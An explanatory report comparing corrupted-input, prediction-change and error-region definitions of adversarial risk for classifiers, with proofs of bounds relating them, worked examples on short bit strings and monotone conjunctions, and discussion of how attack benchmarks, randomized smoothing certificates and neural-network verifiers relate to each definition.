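# Corrupted-input risk and prediction-change risk as definitions of adversarial risk

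## What do the two definitions say?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial risk is the probability that a small change to an ordinary input makes it fail. Interest in this quantity grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that good image classifiers could mislabel photographs after changes that a person could hardly see. Researchers have since defined adversarial risk in several ways. The formulas look almost alike but differ in which label they treat as correct once the input has changed.

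This report compares two of these formulas, corrupted-input risk and prediction-change risk, against a third, error-region risk. Error-region risk is the standard because it counts a failure only when the classifier is wrong about the changed input itself.

The definitions share the same notation. The classifier h assigns the label h(x) to an input x. Inputs are drawn at random from a data distribution D, which describes how often each input occurs, and every probability below is over x from D. The true label function c gives the correct label of every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. For photographs, c(x) is roughly the label an attentive person would give. The adversary is an imaginary opponent who can alter an input by at most a distance r, called the budget. The perturbation ball B_r(x) is the set of all inputs within distance r of x, including x itself.

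For an image, the input is a list of pixel values, and the distance between two images is often measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly and found altered copies that it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1.

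Theorists often prefer inputs that are strings of zeros and ones, with the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The ball of radius 1 around 110 contains four strings: 110, 010, 100 and 111. When the strings are short, one can list every input and check every claim by hand.

### Three conditions for failure

Without an adversary, the usual measure is the standard risk, Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]. The adversarial versions let a changed input x′ range over the ball:

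- Corrupted-input risk (CI): Pr[some x′ in B_r(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x)]
- Prediction-change risk (PC): Pr[some x′ in B_r(x) has h(x′) ≠ h(x)]
- Error-region risk (ER): Pr[some x′ in B_r(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

The definitions differ only in the label with which h(x′) is compared, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by that label. At r = 0 the ball contains only x, so corrupted-input risk (CI) and error-region risk (ER) both reduce to the standard risk, while prediction-change risk (PC) is zero for every classifier, however inaccurate.

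The phrase "some point in the ball is misclassified" can describe either CI or ER, depending on what "misclassified" means. Under CI, a point x′ counts as misclassified when its predicted label differs from the true label of the centre, x, whereas under ER the comparison is with the true label of x′ itself.

An example with three-bit strings, all equally likely, shows how the definitions differ. Let the true label be 1 when at least two bits are 1, and let the classifier h return 1 only when the first two bits are both 1. Then h is wrong on 011 and 101, so its standard risk is 1/4. Suppose the adversary can flip at most one bit. Starting from 110, it can reach 111, 010 and 100. The prediction changes from 1 to 0 on 010 and 100, so 110 counts as a failure under the corrupted-input (CI) and prediction-change (PC) definitions. It does not count as a failure under the error-region (ER) definition,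 because h correctly labels 110 and 111 as 1 and 010 and 100 as 0. Starting from 001, the adversary can reach 000, 011 and 101. h returns 0 on all four strings, which matches the true label of 001, so 001 is not a failure under CI or PC. It is a failure under ER, because the true label of 011 and 101 is 1.

All three risks happen to equal 3/4 over the eight strings, but ER counts a different set of inputs than CI and PC do. CI and PC agree on every string in this example, and they can disagree only at an input that h already gets wrong.

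What drives ER away from CI here is that the true label itself changes inside the ball. The truth-change probability measures how often that happens:

T_r = Pr[some x′ in B_r(x) has c(x′) ≠ c(x)]

This is the PC formula with c in place of h, so T_r is the prediction-change risk of the true label function. In the example, T_1 is 3/4 because one flip can change the majority everywhere except at 000 and 111. By contrast, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, expect that sufficiently small changes to images or voice recordings usually don't change a person's judgement of the label. Where no true label changes, CI and ER are equal.

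### Risk at a budget and distance to failure

Risk is the probability of failure under a fixed budget. Robustness, as this literature uses the term, has no fixed budget. It is the smallest radius r at which the ball around x contains a failure, averaged over the data distribution. Each of the three failure conditions has its own version of robustness.

For ER the geometry is simple. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h is wrong, and robustness is the expected distance from x to that set. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, describe ER in the same picture: expand the error region by r in every direction, and ER is the probability that x lands in the expanded set. They also link the two quantities by an integral over all budgets z from zero upwards:

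robustness = ∫ (1 − risk at budget z) dz

The term in brackets is the share of inputs whose nearest failure is farther than z, and summing those shares over all z gives the average distance. In the three-bit example, ER is 1/4 at budget 0, 3/4 at budget 1 and 1 at budget 2, so the robustness is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 flip. The CI version is also 1, and the PC version is 1.25 because the two strings that h gets wrong still need a flip to count as failures under PC.

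Risk and robustness can rank classifiers differently. Suppose the nearest failure for one classifier is at distance 1 for half of the inputs and at distance 9 for the rest, while for a second classifier it is at distance 4 for all inputs. The first has the higher robustness, with an average distance of 5 against 4. But at a budget of 2, the first classifier's risk is 1/2 and the second's is 0.

A long distance to failure does not imply an accurate classifier either. For handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reported the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on the training set to zero. A very heavily regularised linear classifier needed a distortion of 0.14, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, but its test error was 20%, compared with 1.64% for the network.

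### Existence of a bad point

Each formula contains the words "some x′ in B_r(x)", which require only that a bad point exist, not that anyone could find it. Diochnos and colleagues state in the 2018 paper that finding such a point may be computationally infeasible and that the definitions assume an adversary with full access to h, c and D.

Actual searches fall short of that. Szegedy and colleagues describe finding the exact nearest image with a given label as a hard problem in general, so they used an approximate optimisation method. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent (which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss) from each of 100 random points, and they warn that the method does not always reach the closest error. So although a successful search proves that the ball contains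 a failure, an unsuccessful one does not rule one out.

The probability in these formulas is also over x alone, so it doesn't measure how common the bad points are within a ball. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

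### Which labels an evaluator needs

PC doesn't use true labels, so anyone who can run h can in principle study it on unlabelled inputs. CI uses the label of the data point at the centre of each ball, which an ordinary labelled test set supplies.

ER needs far more. Take strings of 1,000 bits and a budget of two flips: each ball then contains 500,501 strings, and ER depends on the true label of every one of them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, note that computing it requires knowledge of the true label function outside the training set, for instance through membership queries, which let a learner pick any input and ask for its label. CI requires only h and the label of x. It also carries over to problems in which no single function accounts for all the labels. (On real-valued inputs a ball contains infinitely many points, and Gourdeau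 and colleagues find it unclear how one would evaluate either risk exactly without further assumptions.)

These requirements have influenced which definition researchers choose. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) call ER "typically not measurable", because perturbed points usually have no labels, and they adopt CI. Diochnos and colleagues (2018) instead keep ER as the default. They separate the definition of a risk from the means of approximating it, and allow that the other two risks might approximate ER when nobody can evaluate c at the perturbed point. That separation seems right, though it leaves open how good those approximations are.

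### Where the definitions came from

The prediction-change definition goes back to the formal part of Szegedy and colleagues' paper. They look for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier h output a chosen label l, and they remark that the task is trivial unless l differs from the label h already gives. This problem doesn't involve the true label. In their prose, however, they describe changes to a correctly classified image that make the classifier get it wrong, which does depend on the true label. The two descriptions agree when h labels the original image correctly and the change leaves its true label the same, so Szegedy and colleagues had little reason to choose between them.

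CI has a different ancestry. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, start from a firm that uses performance records to decide who deserves a bonus, while a manager or a trade union can tamper with the records, say by rounding the working hours up or down. The classifier sees only the tampered record, and its task is to recover the label of the real one. In their notation f is the true label function, ρ(x) is the set of corrupted versions of x that the adversary may choose from, and ℓ is the loss for a wrong prediction. The learner wants to minimise

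E[max over z in ρ(x) of ℓ(h(z), f(x))]

If h always outputs one of the two labels, this is the CI probability, with ρ(x) in place of the ball. Feige and colleagues limit the number of corrupted versions of an input but do not assume a distance between inputs. They also allow the corrupted inputs to form a separate space from the original ones, where f need not be defined. In that case the ER condition is undefined, because a corrupted input has no correct label of its own. They name a 2015 paper by Mansour and others as the closest earlier work. In that paper, the adversary picks the rule for altering inputs before the input appears.

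Madry and colleagues applied the same criterion to neural networks in 2017. Mahloujifar and colleagues trace that version to robust optimisation, the study of how to make decisions that still work well under the worst data allowed, and note that it resembles the model of corrupted inputs.

ER first appeared, unnamed, in *Adversarial Spheres*, which relates the probability of a test error to the average distance from an input to the nearest error, on an artificial problem built from spheres. Identifying the nearest error requires judging each point by its own true label. The 2018 taxonomy by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody then formally defined ER and placed it alongside PC and CI.

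Papers use different names for the two definitions. Gourdeau and colleagues call ER "exact in the ball", because h must agree exactly with c throughout the ball, and CI "constant in the ball", because h must give every point in the ball the same label, the correct one for x. The term "adversarial risk" is the least reliable, because Mahloujifar and colleagues use it for ER and Wang and colleagues use it for CI.

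| Risk | Failure at x′ | True labels needed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-input (CI) | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Data points only | Corrupted-instance risk (Diochnos and colleagues, 2018); constant-in-the-ball risk (Gourdeau and colleagues); adversarial risk (Wang and colleagues) |
| Prediction-change (PC) | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | None | No separate name in these papers |
| Error-region (ER) | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Every point of every ball | Exact-in-the-ball risk (Gourdeau and colleagues); adversarial risk (Mahloujifar and colleagues) |

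## How far apart can the two risks be, and which one do tests report?

Corrupted-input risk (CI) is never smaller than prediction-change risk (PC), and it exceeds PC by at most the standard risk, so the two are close for an accurate classifier but can be far apart for one that is often wrong. Most published robustness percentages measure CI. Many guarantees for single inputs, however, show only that the prediction stays the same, which is the PC condition.

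### Proof of the bounds

If an input x is a failure under PC, its ball contains a point x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x). The prediction h(x) may be correct or incorrect.

- If h is right about x, then h(x) = c(x). Since h(x′) differs from h(x), it also differs from c(x), so x is a failure under CI.
- If h is wrong about x, then h(x) ≠ c(x). The ball includes x, so x is a failure under CI before the adversary changes anything.

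Every PC failure is thus a CI failure, and PC ≤ CI.

Now take a CI failure that is not a PC failure. Because the prediction never changes, h gives the label h(x) to every point in the ball. Some point in the ball has a predicted label other than c(x), so h(x) must be wrong. Such an input is stably wrong: h misclassifies it and gives the same wrong label everywhere the adversary can reach. Conversely, every stably wrong input is a failure under CI but not under PC. The CI failures therefore consist of the PC failures and the stably wrong inputs, with no overlap, and the probabilities add:

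CI = PC + Pr[x is stably wrong]

Since h misclassifies every stably wrong input, their probability cannot exceed the standard risk. This gives

PC ≤ CI ≤ PC + standard risk

The proof works for any number of labels and any notion of distance, but it requires that the adversary be allowed to leave the input unchanged. If the adversary had to change x, and every allowed change turned a wrong prediction into a right one, x would be a failure under PC but not under CI.

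CI equals PC when no inputs are stably wrong, as in the three-bit example, where one flip could change the prediction on both misclassified strings. CI reaches the upper bound when every misclassified input is stably wrong, as with a classifier that gives all inputs the same label. If h makes no errors, the two bounds are equal, so the two risks are too.

The gap also depends on the budget r. It equals the standard risk at r = 0 and can shrink but never grow as r increases, because some misclassified inputs come within distance r of an input with a different prediction. In the three-bit example, the gap is 1/4 for budgets below one flip and zero for budgets of one flip or more. Integrating it over all budgets gives 1/4 of a flip, which is the difference between the PC robustness of 1.25 and the CI robustness of 1.

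### A test set of 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and we know for each input whether the prediction changes anywhere in its ball.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at x | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong at x | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

PC is 340/1,000, or 34%. CI also includes the 60 stably wrong inputs, so it is 40%, 6 points higher. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right throughout the ball, is 60%. The upper bound on CI is 34% + 10% = 44%. CI is below this bound because the prediction changes for 40 of the 100 wrong inputs, and the sum counts those 40 twice.

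Those 40 inputs count as failures under PC even if the change corrects the mistake. With only two possible labels, the change always corrects it, because the only label other than the wrong one is the true label of x.

Researchers often report an attack success rate instead, usually over the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Here it is 300/900, or 33.3%. One can convert it into CI if the standard risk is known:

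CI = standard risk + (1 − standard risk) × attack success rate

In the example this is 10% + 90% × 1/3 = 40%. PC can't be calculated this way, because the success rate contains no information about the 100 inputs the model gets wrong.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier gets 800 inputs right, with a changeable prediction on 240 of them, and 200 wrong, with a changeable prediction on 20. Its attack success rate is 30% and its PC is 26%, both better than the first classifier's, but its CI is worse, at 44%. Its PC is lower partly because its prediction cannot be changed on 180 of the inputs it gets wrong.

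### Natural error and boundary error

A different split of CI is better known. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call CI the robust error and the standard risk the natural error, and write

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels x correctly but x lies within r of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. In the example, 40% = 10% + 30%.

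Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but whose prediction can change. PC also counts the 40 wrong inputs whose prediction can change, so PC is 34% and boundary error is 30%. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a changing prediction and neither includes the stably wrong inputs. In general, boundary error ≤ PC ≤ CI.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises the sum of two penalties. The first measures how far the output at x is from the true label. The second measures the largest difference between the output at x and the output at any x′ in the ball, and does not use the label. This second penalty is a smooth stand-in for PC, which is hard to minimise because a count of changed predictions jumps as the network's parameters vary. TRADES therefore targets standard risk plus PC, the upper bound derived above, rather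 than CI itself. In the example that sum is 44%, with the 40 wrong but changeable inputs counted twice. Zhang and colleagues point out one advantage, which is that unlabelled data can help to estimate the second penalty.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, show that training can change the maximum gap between the two risks. As they raised the weight on the second penalty from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under their attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The measured boundary error therefore fell from 64.8% to 31.1%. But the standard risk, which is the most by which CI can exceed PC, rose from 8.7% to 18.3%. So the two definitions may differ more for a robustly trained network than for an ordinary one, even though the robust network has a lower CI.

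### What attacks and certificates can prove

The table above assumed complete knowledge of every ball, which evaluators rarely have. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for the usual perturbation balls, even for a single-layer network, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

An attack can miss failures, so the share of inputs on which it succeeds is a lower bound on the risk. A certificate is a proof that the ball around an input contains no bad point. A certification method can fail to find a proof for a safe input, so the share of inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on the risk. For robust accuracy, attacks instead give an upper bound and certificates a lower one.

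Suppose that an attack on the 1,000 inputs finds 280 of the 300 correct inputs with a changeable prediction, and that a certifier covers 550 of the 600 that are right throughout the ball. CI then lies between 38% and 45%. (These bounds hold for the test set, and an estimate for the whole data distribution adds sampling error.)

Because PC ≤ CI, a lower bound on PC is also a lower bound on CI, and an upper bound on CI is also an upper bound on PC. The reverse inferences are not valid. For example, the attack shows that CI is at least 38%, but 38% is not a lower bound on PC, which is 34%.

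### Attack benchmarks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new classifier. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth needs no access to the network's internals. The paper defines an adversarial example as a point that is near a correctly labeled input but has a different predicted label. Since h(x) and c(x) are the same at the original input, the search does not distinguish CI from PC. The difference comes from how the final score treats inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

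RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, reports robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of data points on which the classifier predicts the correct class under every allowed change. An input that is misclassified before any change fails this condition, so robust accuracy equals one minus CI. The reported score is an upper bound on that value, because attacks can miss changes that cause errors. Croce and colleagues also explain that evaluators typically choose the budget so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, in which case CI also equals error-region risk. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common image corruptions such as noise, but it measures neither risk because it reports average accuracy over the corrupted images and does not search for a worst case.

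In a 2021 snapshot of the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 entry had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23%. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 of its range, its robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under a slightly stronger evaluation. CI was therefore at least 33.44% on the test set. Since the standard risk was 7.77%, PC was at least 25.67%. The leaderboard does not report PC, but for a classifier this accurate the identity limits it to a fairly narrow range.

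How tight these lower bounds are depends on the attack. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 models by more than 10% compared with the original evaluations. One cause they identify for the earlier overestimates is the scale of a network's output scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no prediction, so CI and PC stay the same. But very large scores can make the gradient of the usual training loss round to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. When they divided the scores of one CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

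Attack success rates in Rossolini (2026), *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, show the same dependence. The paper tested image classifiers on ImageNet photographs. With a Euclidean budget of 1.0, a one-step attack succeeded against the network ViT-B in 40.4% of cases, while a 20-step version of projected gradient descent succeeded in 86.6%. The network and budget were the same, so the lower rate reflects only a weaker search.

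Rossolini judges an attack's success by the true label of the original image. In his comparison of attacks with random noise, the misclassification rates cover only images that the network classified correctly beforehand, so they correspond to the 33.3% in the worked example. Such a rate alone doesn't determine CI or PC. He also measured how isolated the misclassified points were. Against the network ResNet-50, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, the 20-step attack succeeded on almost every image. Random noise of the same size, slightly biased towards the direction the attack had found, caused an error in only about 1.5% of draws.

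### Certified accuracy in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g out of an existing one, f. The label g(x) is the one that f is most likely to give to x plus random Gaussian noise. The advantage is that one can prove how far this label persists, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p_A the probability of the most likely label. With two possible labels and p_A above one half, g gives the same label to every point within a Euclidean distance of less than

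R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

This is because moving x by a distance d also moves the noisy inputs around it. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from random samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen high probability.

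This theorem rules out a PC failure at x without referring to the true label. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) call a classifier "adversarially robust" on a set if its prediction is constant there, and "robustly correct" if the prediction equals the true label throughout. The certificate establishes both properties when g is right about x, but when g is wrong, it proves that g makes the same wrong prediction throughout the certified region. The share of inputs that are wrong and certified is therefore a lower bound on the gap between CI and PC. An evaluator with a labelled test set could report this share with little extra work.

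Published scores count an input only if its prediction is both certified and correct. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, so CI is at most 51%. The bound on PC depends on how many of the 33% of inputs that the classifier did not get right also had certificates. If all of them did, PC is at most 18%. If none did, the certificates show only that PC is at most 51%. At a radius of 3, where ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy 12%, these two bounds on PC are 32% and 88%. When error rates are this high, a CI score barely narrows the range of possible values for PC.

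Another common summary is the average certified radius, which counts R for each correctly classified input and zero for each misclassified one. It gives a certified low estimate of the average distance to a CI failure. Sun and colleagues found ten smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Eight reported this average, and seven based the claim on it alone. Sun and colleagues argue against this practice, partly because a classifier that always outputs one class can achieve an arbitrarily large average.

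Research on certified training outside smoothing also scores networks against the true label. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) define a classifier as robust at a labelled example only if it gives every point in the ball that example's label. They report that existing methods raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which lowered the certified upper bound on corrupted-input risk from 46.11% to 37.16%.

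### Verification of neural networks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property throughout a ball, or to find a counterexample. Which risk it bears on depends on the property that the user writes down. Cohen and colleagues describe exact verifiers as deciding whether any allowed change alters the prediction, which is the PC condition at one input. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, show that the literature contains several different properties. Two of them matter most here:

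- Classification robustness requires the label from the dataset to have the highest score throughout the ball. An input that violates it is a CI failure.
- Standard robustness requires the network's output scores at x′ to stay within a distance δ of its scores at x. It uses no true label.

Standard robustness concerns a network's scores rather than its final label, so it is not the same as the absence of a PC failure, although the two look similar. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurred digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, the prediction has changed although the scores have barely moved. If the confidence instead rises to 91%, the prediction stays the same despite a large change in the scores.

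The difference was large in their measurements. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing so that its output could change only in proportion to the change in the input, then ran a verifier on 200 test images. Standard robustness held for 100% of the images and classification robustness for 34%. If standard robustness ruled out PC failures, the remaining 66% would all be stably wrong inputs, and the network would have to misclassify at least that many. A somewhat larger network trained in the same way misclassified only 13.4%. More likely, standard robustness allowed the label to change because the tolerance δ was set at 10 on scores between −100 and 100.

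The same authors argue that a training constraint should refer to the network's current output rather than the true label. Otherwise, a term meant only for stability also penalizes a network that is stable around x but wrong about it, and the developer can no longer weigh accuracy and stability separately. This is a good reason to prefer a PC-like term in training, where another term already covers accuracy. A published score has no separate accuracy measure beside it unless the evaluator adds one. Wang and colleagues describe a similar division in practice, where measures for a single input usually use PC, while adversarial accuracy over a dataset uses CI.

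When a verifier runs only on inputs that the network classifies correctly, h(x) equals the dataset label, so the query is the same with either one. The distinction matters when the results are reported as a percentage. Dividing the number of proofs by the number of correctly classified inputs gives a counterpart to the attack success rate, whereas dividing by the number of all inputs gives certified accuracy.

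### Reworded questions to language models

The distinction also applies when a language model is asked the same question in several wordings, with the set of allowed wordings replacing the ball. If the evaluator requires every answer to match an answer key, the failure rate is a corrupted-input risk. If the evaluator requires only that the answers match the model's answer to the original wording, it is a prediction-change risk. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France in every wording fails the first test but passes the second. Average accuracy over the wordings is neither risk, because one wrong answer lowers the average only slightly but is enough for a failure under corrupted-input risk.

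## What do the definitions give where everything can be computed?

On real data, an evaluator can usually only bound corrupted-input risk (CI) and prediction-change risk (PC), and cannot determine error-region risk (ER). For short bit strings with a simple true rule, one can calculate all three exactly, and CI and PC rank some classifiers in the opposite order to ER.

Most of the rules in this section are monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction returns 1 when all of a chosen set of bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It never requires a bit to be 0. Diochnos and colleagues (2018) chose this class because it is one of the most basic learning problems, in which the learner only has to find out which bits matter. All input strings are equally likely, and the adversary may flip up to r bits.

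### Four bits and one flip

The inputs are strings of four bits, and the true rule is c = x1 AND x2, so the true label is 1 on 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The adversary may flip one bit. The table compares three classifiers: the true rule, the AND of all four bits, and a classifier that always returns 0.

| Classifier | Standard risk | PC | CI | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c itself | 0 | 12/16 | 12/16 | 0 |
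| AND of all four bits | 3/16 | 5/16 | 6/16 | 10/16 |
| Constant 0 | 4/16 | 0 | 4/16 | 12/16 |

The four-bit AND returns 1 only on 1111, and these strings make up its row:

- Standard risk: it is wrong on 1100, 1101 and 1110.
- PC: its prediction can change at 1111 and at the four strings one flip away, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.
- CI: the same five strings fail, and so does 1100. That string is stably wrong, because its true label is 1 and the classifier returns 0 on it and on everything within one flip.
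- ER: the three misclassified strings fail, as do 1111 and the six strings 0100, 0101, 0110, 1000, 1001 and 1010.

The six strings at the end of the ER entry have a true label of 0, and the classifier returns 0 throughout their balls, so they are safe under PC and CI. They fail under ER because one flip can make the first two bits both 1, which changes the true label to 1. The strings 0111 and 1011 fail under PC and CI but are safe under ER. One flip turns either of them into 1111, which changes the prediction from 0 to 1, but the true label changes too, so the classifier is right about 1111.

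Under ER, the true rule is the best of the three classifiers and the constant is the worst, the same order as under standard risk. The order is reversed under both PC and CI, so the constant is the best and the true rule is the worst.

The reversal also occurs when every classifier is a monotone conjunction, which the constant 0 is not. The rule x1 AND x2 AND x3 has a PC, a CI and an ER of 8/16 each, which puts it between the true rule and the four-bit AND under every definition. ER therefore puts these three conjunctions in the opposite order from PC and CI. On longer strings, adding more redundant bits to the classifier moves its PC down towards 0, its CI down towards 4/16 and its ER up towards 12/16. These are the values for the constant 0, which a very long AND closely resembles because it rarely returns 1.

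Robustness, the average number of flips to the nearest failure, gives the same reversal:

| Classifier | PC robustness | CI robustness | ER robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| c itself | 1.25 | 1.25 | Infinite |
| AND of all four bits | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Constant 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

The constant function has infinite CI robustness even though it is wrong on a quarter of the strings. Those four strings have distance zero, but on the other twelve no number of flips makes the function return 1, so the average distance is infinite.

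Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that at a budget of one flip the constant 0 has a lower CI than the true rule whenever the true rule is a monotone conjunction, whatever its length. If the true rule uses k bits, the constant fails only on the strings whose true label is 1, which make up 1/2^k of all strings. The true rule fails wherever one flip can change its output, which happens when all k of its bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. Its CI is therefore (k + 1)/2^k, which is k + 1 times as high as the constant's.

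### Formulas for rules of any length

Diochnos and colleagues extend the calculation by sorting the bits according to which rules use them. Let m be the number of bits that both c and h use, u the number that only c uses, and w the number that only h uses. The classifier has size |h| = m + w, and the true rule has size |c| = m + u. For the four-bit AND above, m = 2, u = 0 and w = 2.

The standard risk follows from how often each rule returns 1. The classifier does so on a share 2^(−|h|) of the strings, the true rule on 2^(−|c|), and both together on 2^(−m−u−w). The two disagree when exactly one of them returns 1, so

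standard risk = 2^(−|h|) + 2^(−|c|) − 2 · 2^(−m−u−w)

For PC, only the bits in h matter. If i of them are 0, the adversary must flip all i to make h return 1. If none is 0, a single flip makes h return 0. So for any budget of at least one flip, a string fails exactly when at most r of the bits in h are 0. With C(k, i) for the number of ways to choose i items from k,

PC = 2^(−|h|) · Σ_{i≤r} C(|h|, i)

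This is the probability of at most r tails in |h| tosses of a fair coin, and it does not depend on the true rule. Adding another bit to h lowers PC, or leaves it at 1 if the budget is large enough, whether or not the bit affects the true label.

The CI formula has two cases. When r is at least 1 and less than w, Diochnos and colleagues obtain

CI = 2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|) · [Σ_{j≤r} C(|h|, j) − 2^(−u) · Σ_{ξ≤r} C(w, ξ)]

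When r is at least w (and at least 1), CI equals PC. For the four-bit AND with one flip, the formula gives 4/16 + (5 − 3)/16 = 6/16, as in the table.

The formula above follows from the identity CI = PC + Pr[x is stably wrong]. If h returns 1, one flip can always change its prediction, so a stably wrong string must have a true label of 1 and a prediction of 0. All the bits in c are then 1, and more than r of the w extra bits in h are 0, so the adversary cannot change the prediction to 1 with r flips. The probability of such a string is 2^(−|c|) times the chance of more than r tails in w coin tosses. At budgets of one flip or more, CI therefore exceeds PC by at most 2^(−|c|), which is about one in a million if the true rule uses 20 bits.

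ER depends on both rules. An adversary who wants an error must make one rule return 1 and the other return 0. Suppose that a string has j zeros among the shared bits, ζ among the bits that only c uses and ξ among the bits that only h uses. The adversary has to flip all j shared zeros, since neither rule can return 1 otherwise, and then complete whichever rule needs fewer further flips. The total is

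j + min(ζ, ξ) flips

with one extra flip if ζ and ξ are both 0, because both rules would then return 1 and the adversary must break one of them. This applies whenever h and c differ. If they are the same rule, no error exists.

Diochnos and colleagues give lower bounds on ER rather than an exact formula. For a budget r of at most m/2, ER is at least the standard risk times Σ_{j≤r} C(m, j). For the four-bit AND, the bound is 3/16 · (1 + 2) = 9/16. The exact value is 10/16, since the bound leaves out the string 1111. They also show that ER reaches 1 for any h other than c once the budget is 1 + min(|h|, |c|). PC and CI reach 1 only at a budget of |h|.

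Their results for robustness have the same pattern:

- PC robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- CI robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
- ER robustness is infinite if h = c. Otherwise it lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|h|, |c|).

In the PC result, |h|/2 is the average number of zeros among the bits in h, and the small second term accounts for strings with no zeros there, which still need one flip. The ranges for CI and ER are wide, but averaging the required flips over all strings gives more exact values. CI robustness is |h|/2 − w · 2^(−|c|−1) + 2^(−|h|−u), which is very close to |h|/2 unless the true rule is short. When h contains every bit in c and some redundant ones, ER robustness is |c|/2 + 2^(−w). Each redundant bit increases the distance to failure by about half a flip under PC and CI but slightly reduces it under ER.

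The definitions can give extremely different risks. Suppose the true rule is the AND of 20 bits and the classifier is the AND of those 20 and 80 others. Its standard risk is about one in a million. If an adversary can flip up to 21 bits, ER is 1, meaning the adversary can turn every string into one that the classifier gets wrong. CI is still about one in a million, and PC is about two in a billion.

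For this class of rules, the attack is also practical. Diochnos and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a monotone conjunction can reconstruct it with n queries, by submitting each string that has a single 0 and ones elsewhere. The rule returns 0 exactly when it uses the bit set to 0. An attacker who has done this for both h and c can find the smallest set of flips, so the usual worry that a bad point may exist but be impossible to find does not apply.

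### Experiments with FIND-S

The formulas apply to any pair of rules, but a learning algorithm might never produce the pairs on which the definitions disagree. Diochnos and colleagues therefore measured the robustness of rules that two standard algorithms learned.

FIND-S, the simpler of the two, starts with the AND of all n bits. For each training example labeled 1, it removes every bit that is 0 in that example, because such a bit can't be required. With the four-bit true rule from above, the example 1101 removes the third bit and 1110 removes the fourth, which leaves x1 AND x2. Examples labeled 0 change nothing, so if all the training examples are labeled 0, FIND-S returns the four-bit AND in the middle row of the table.

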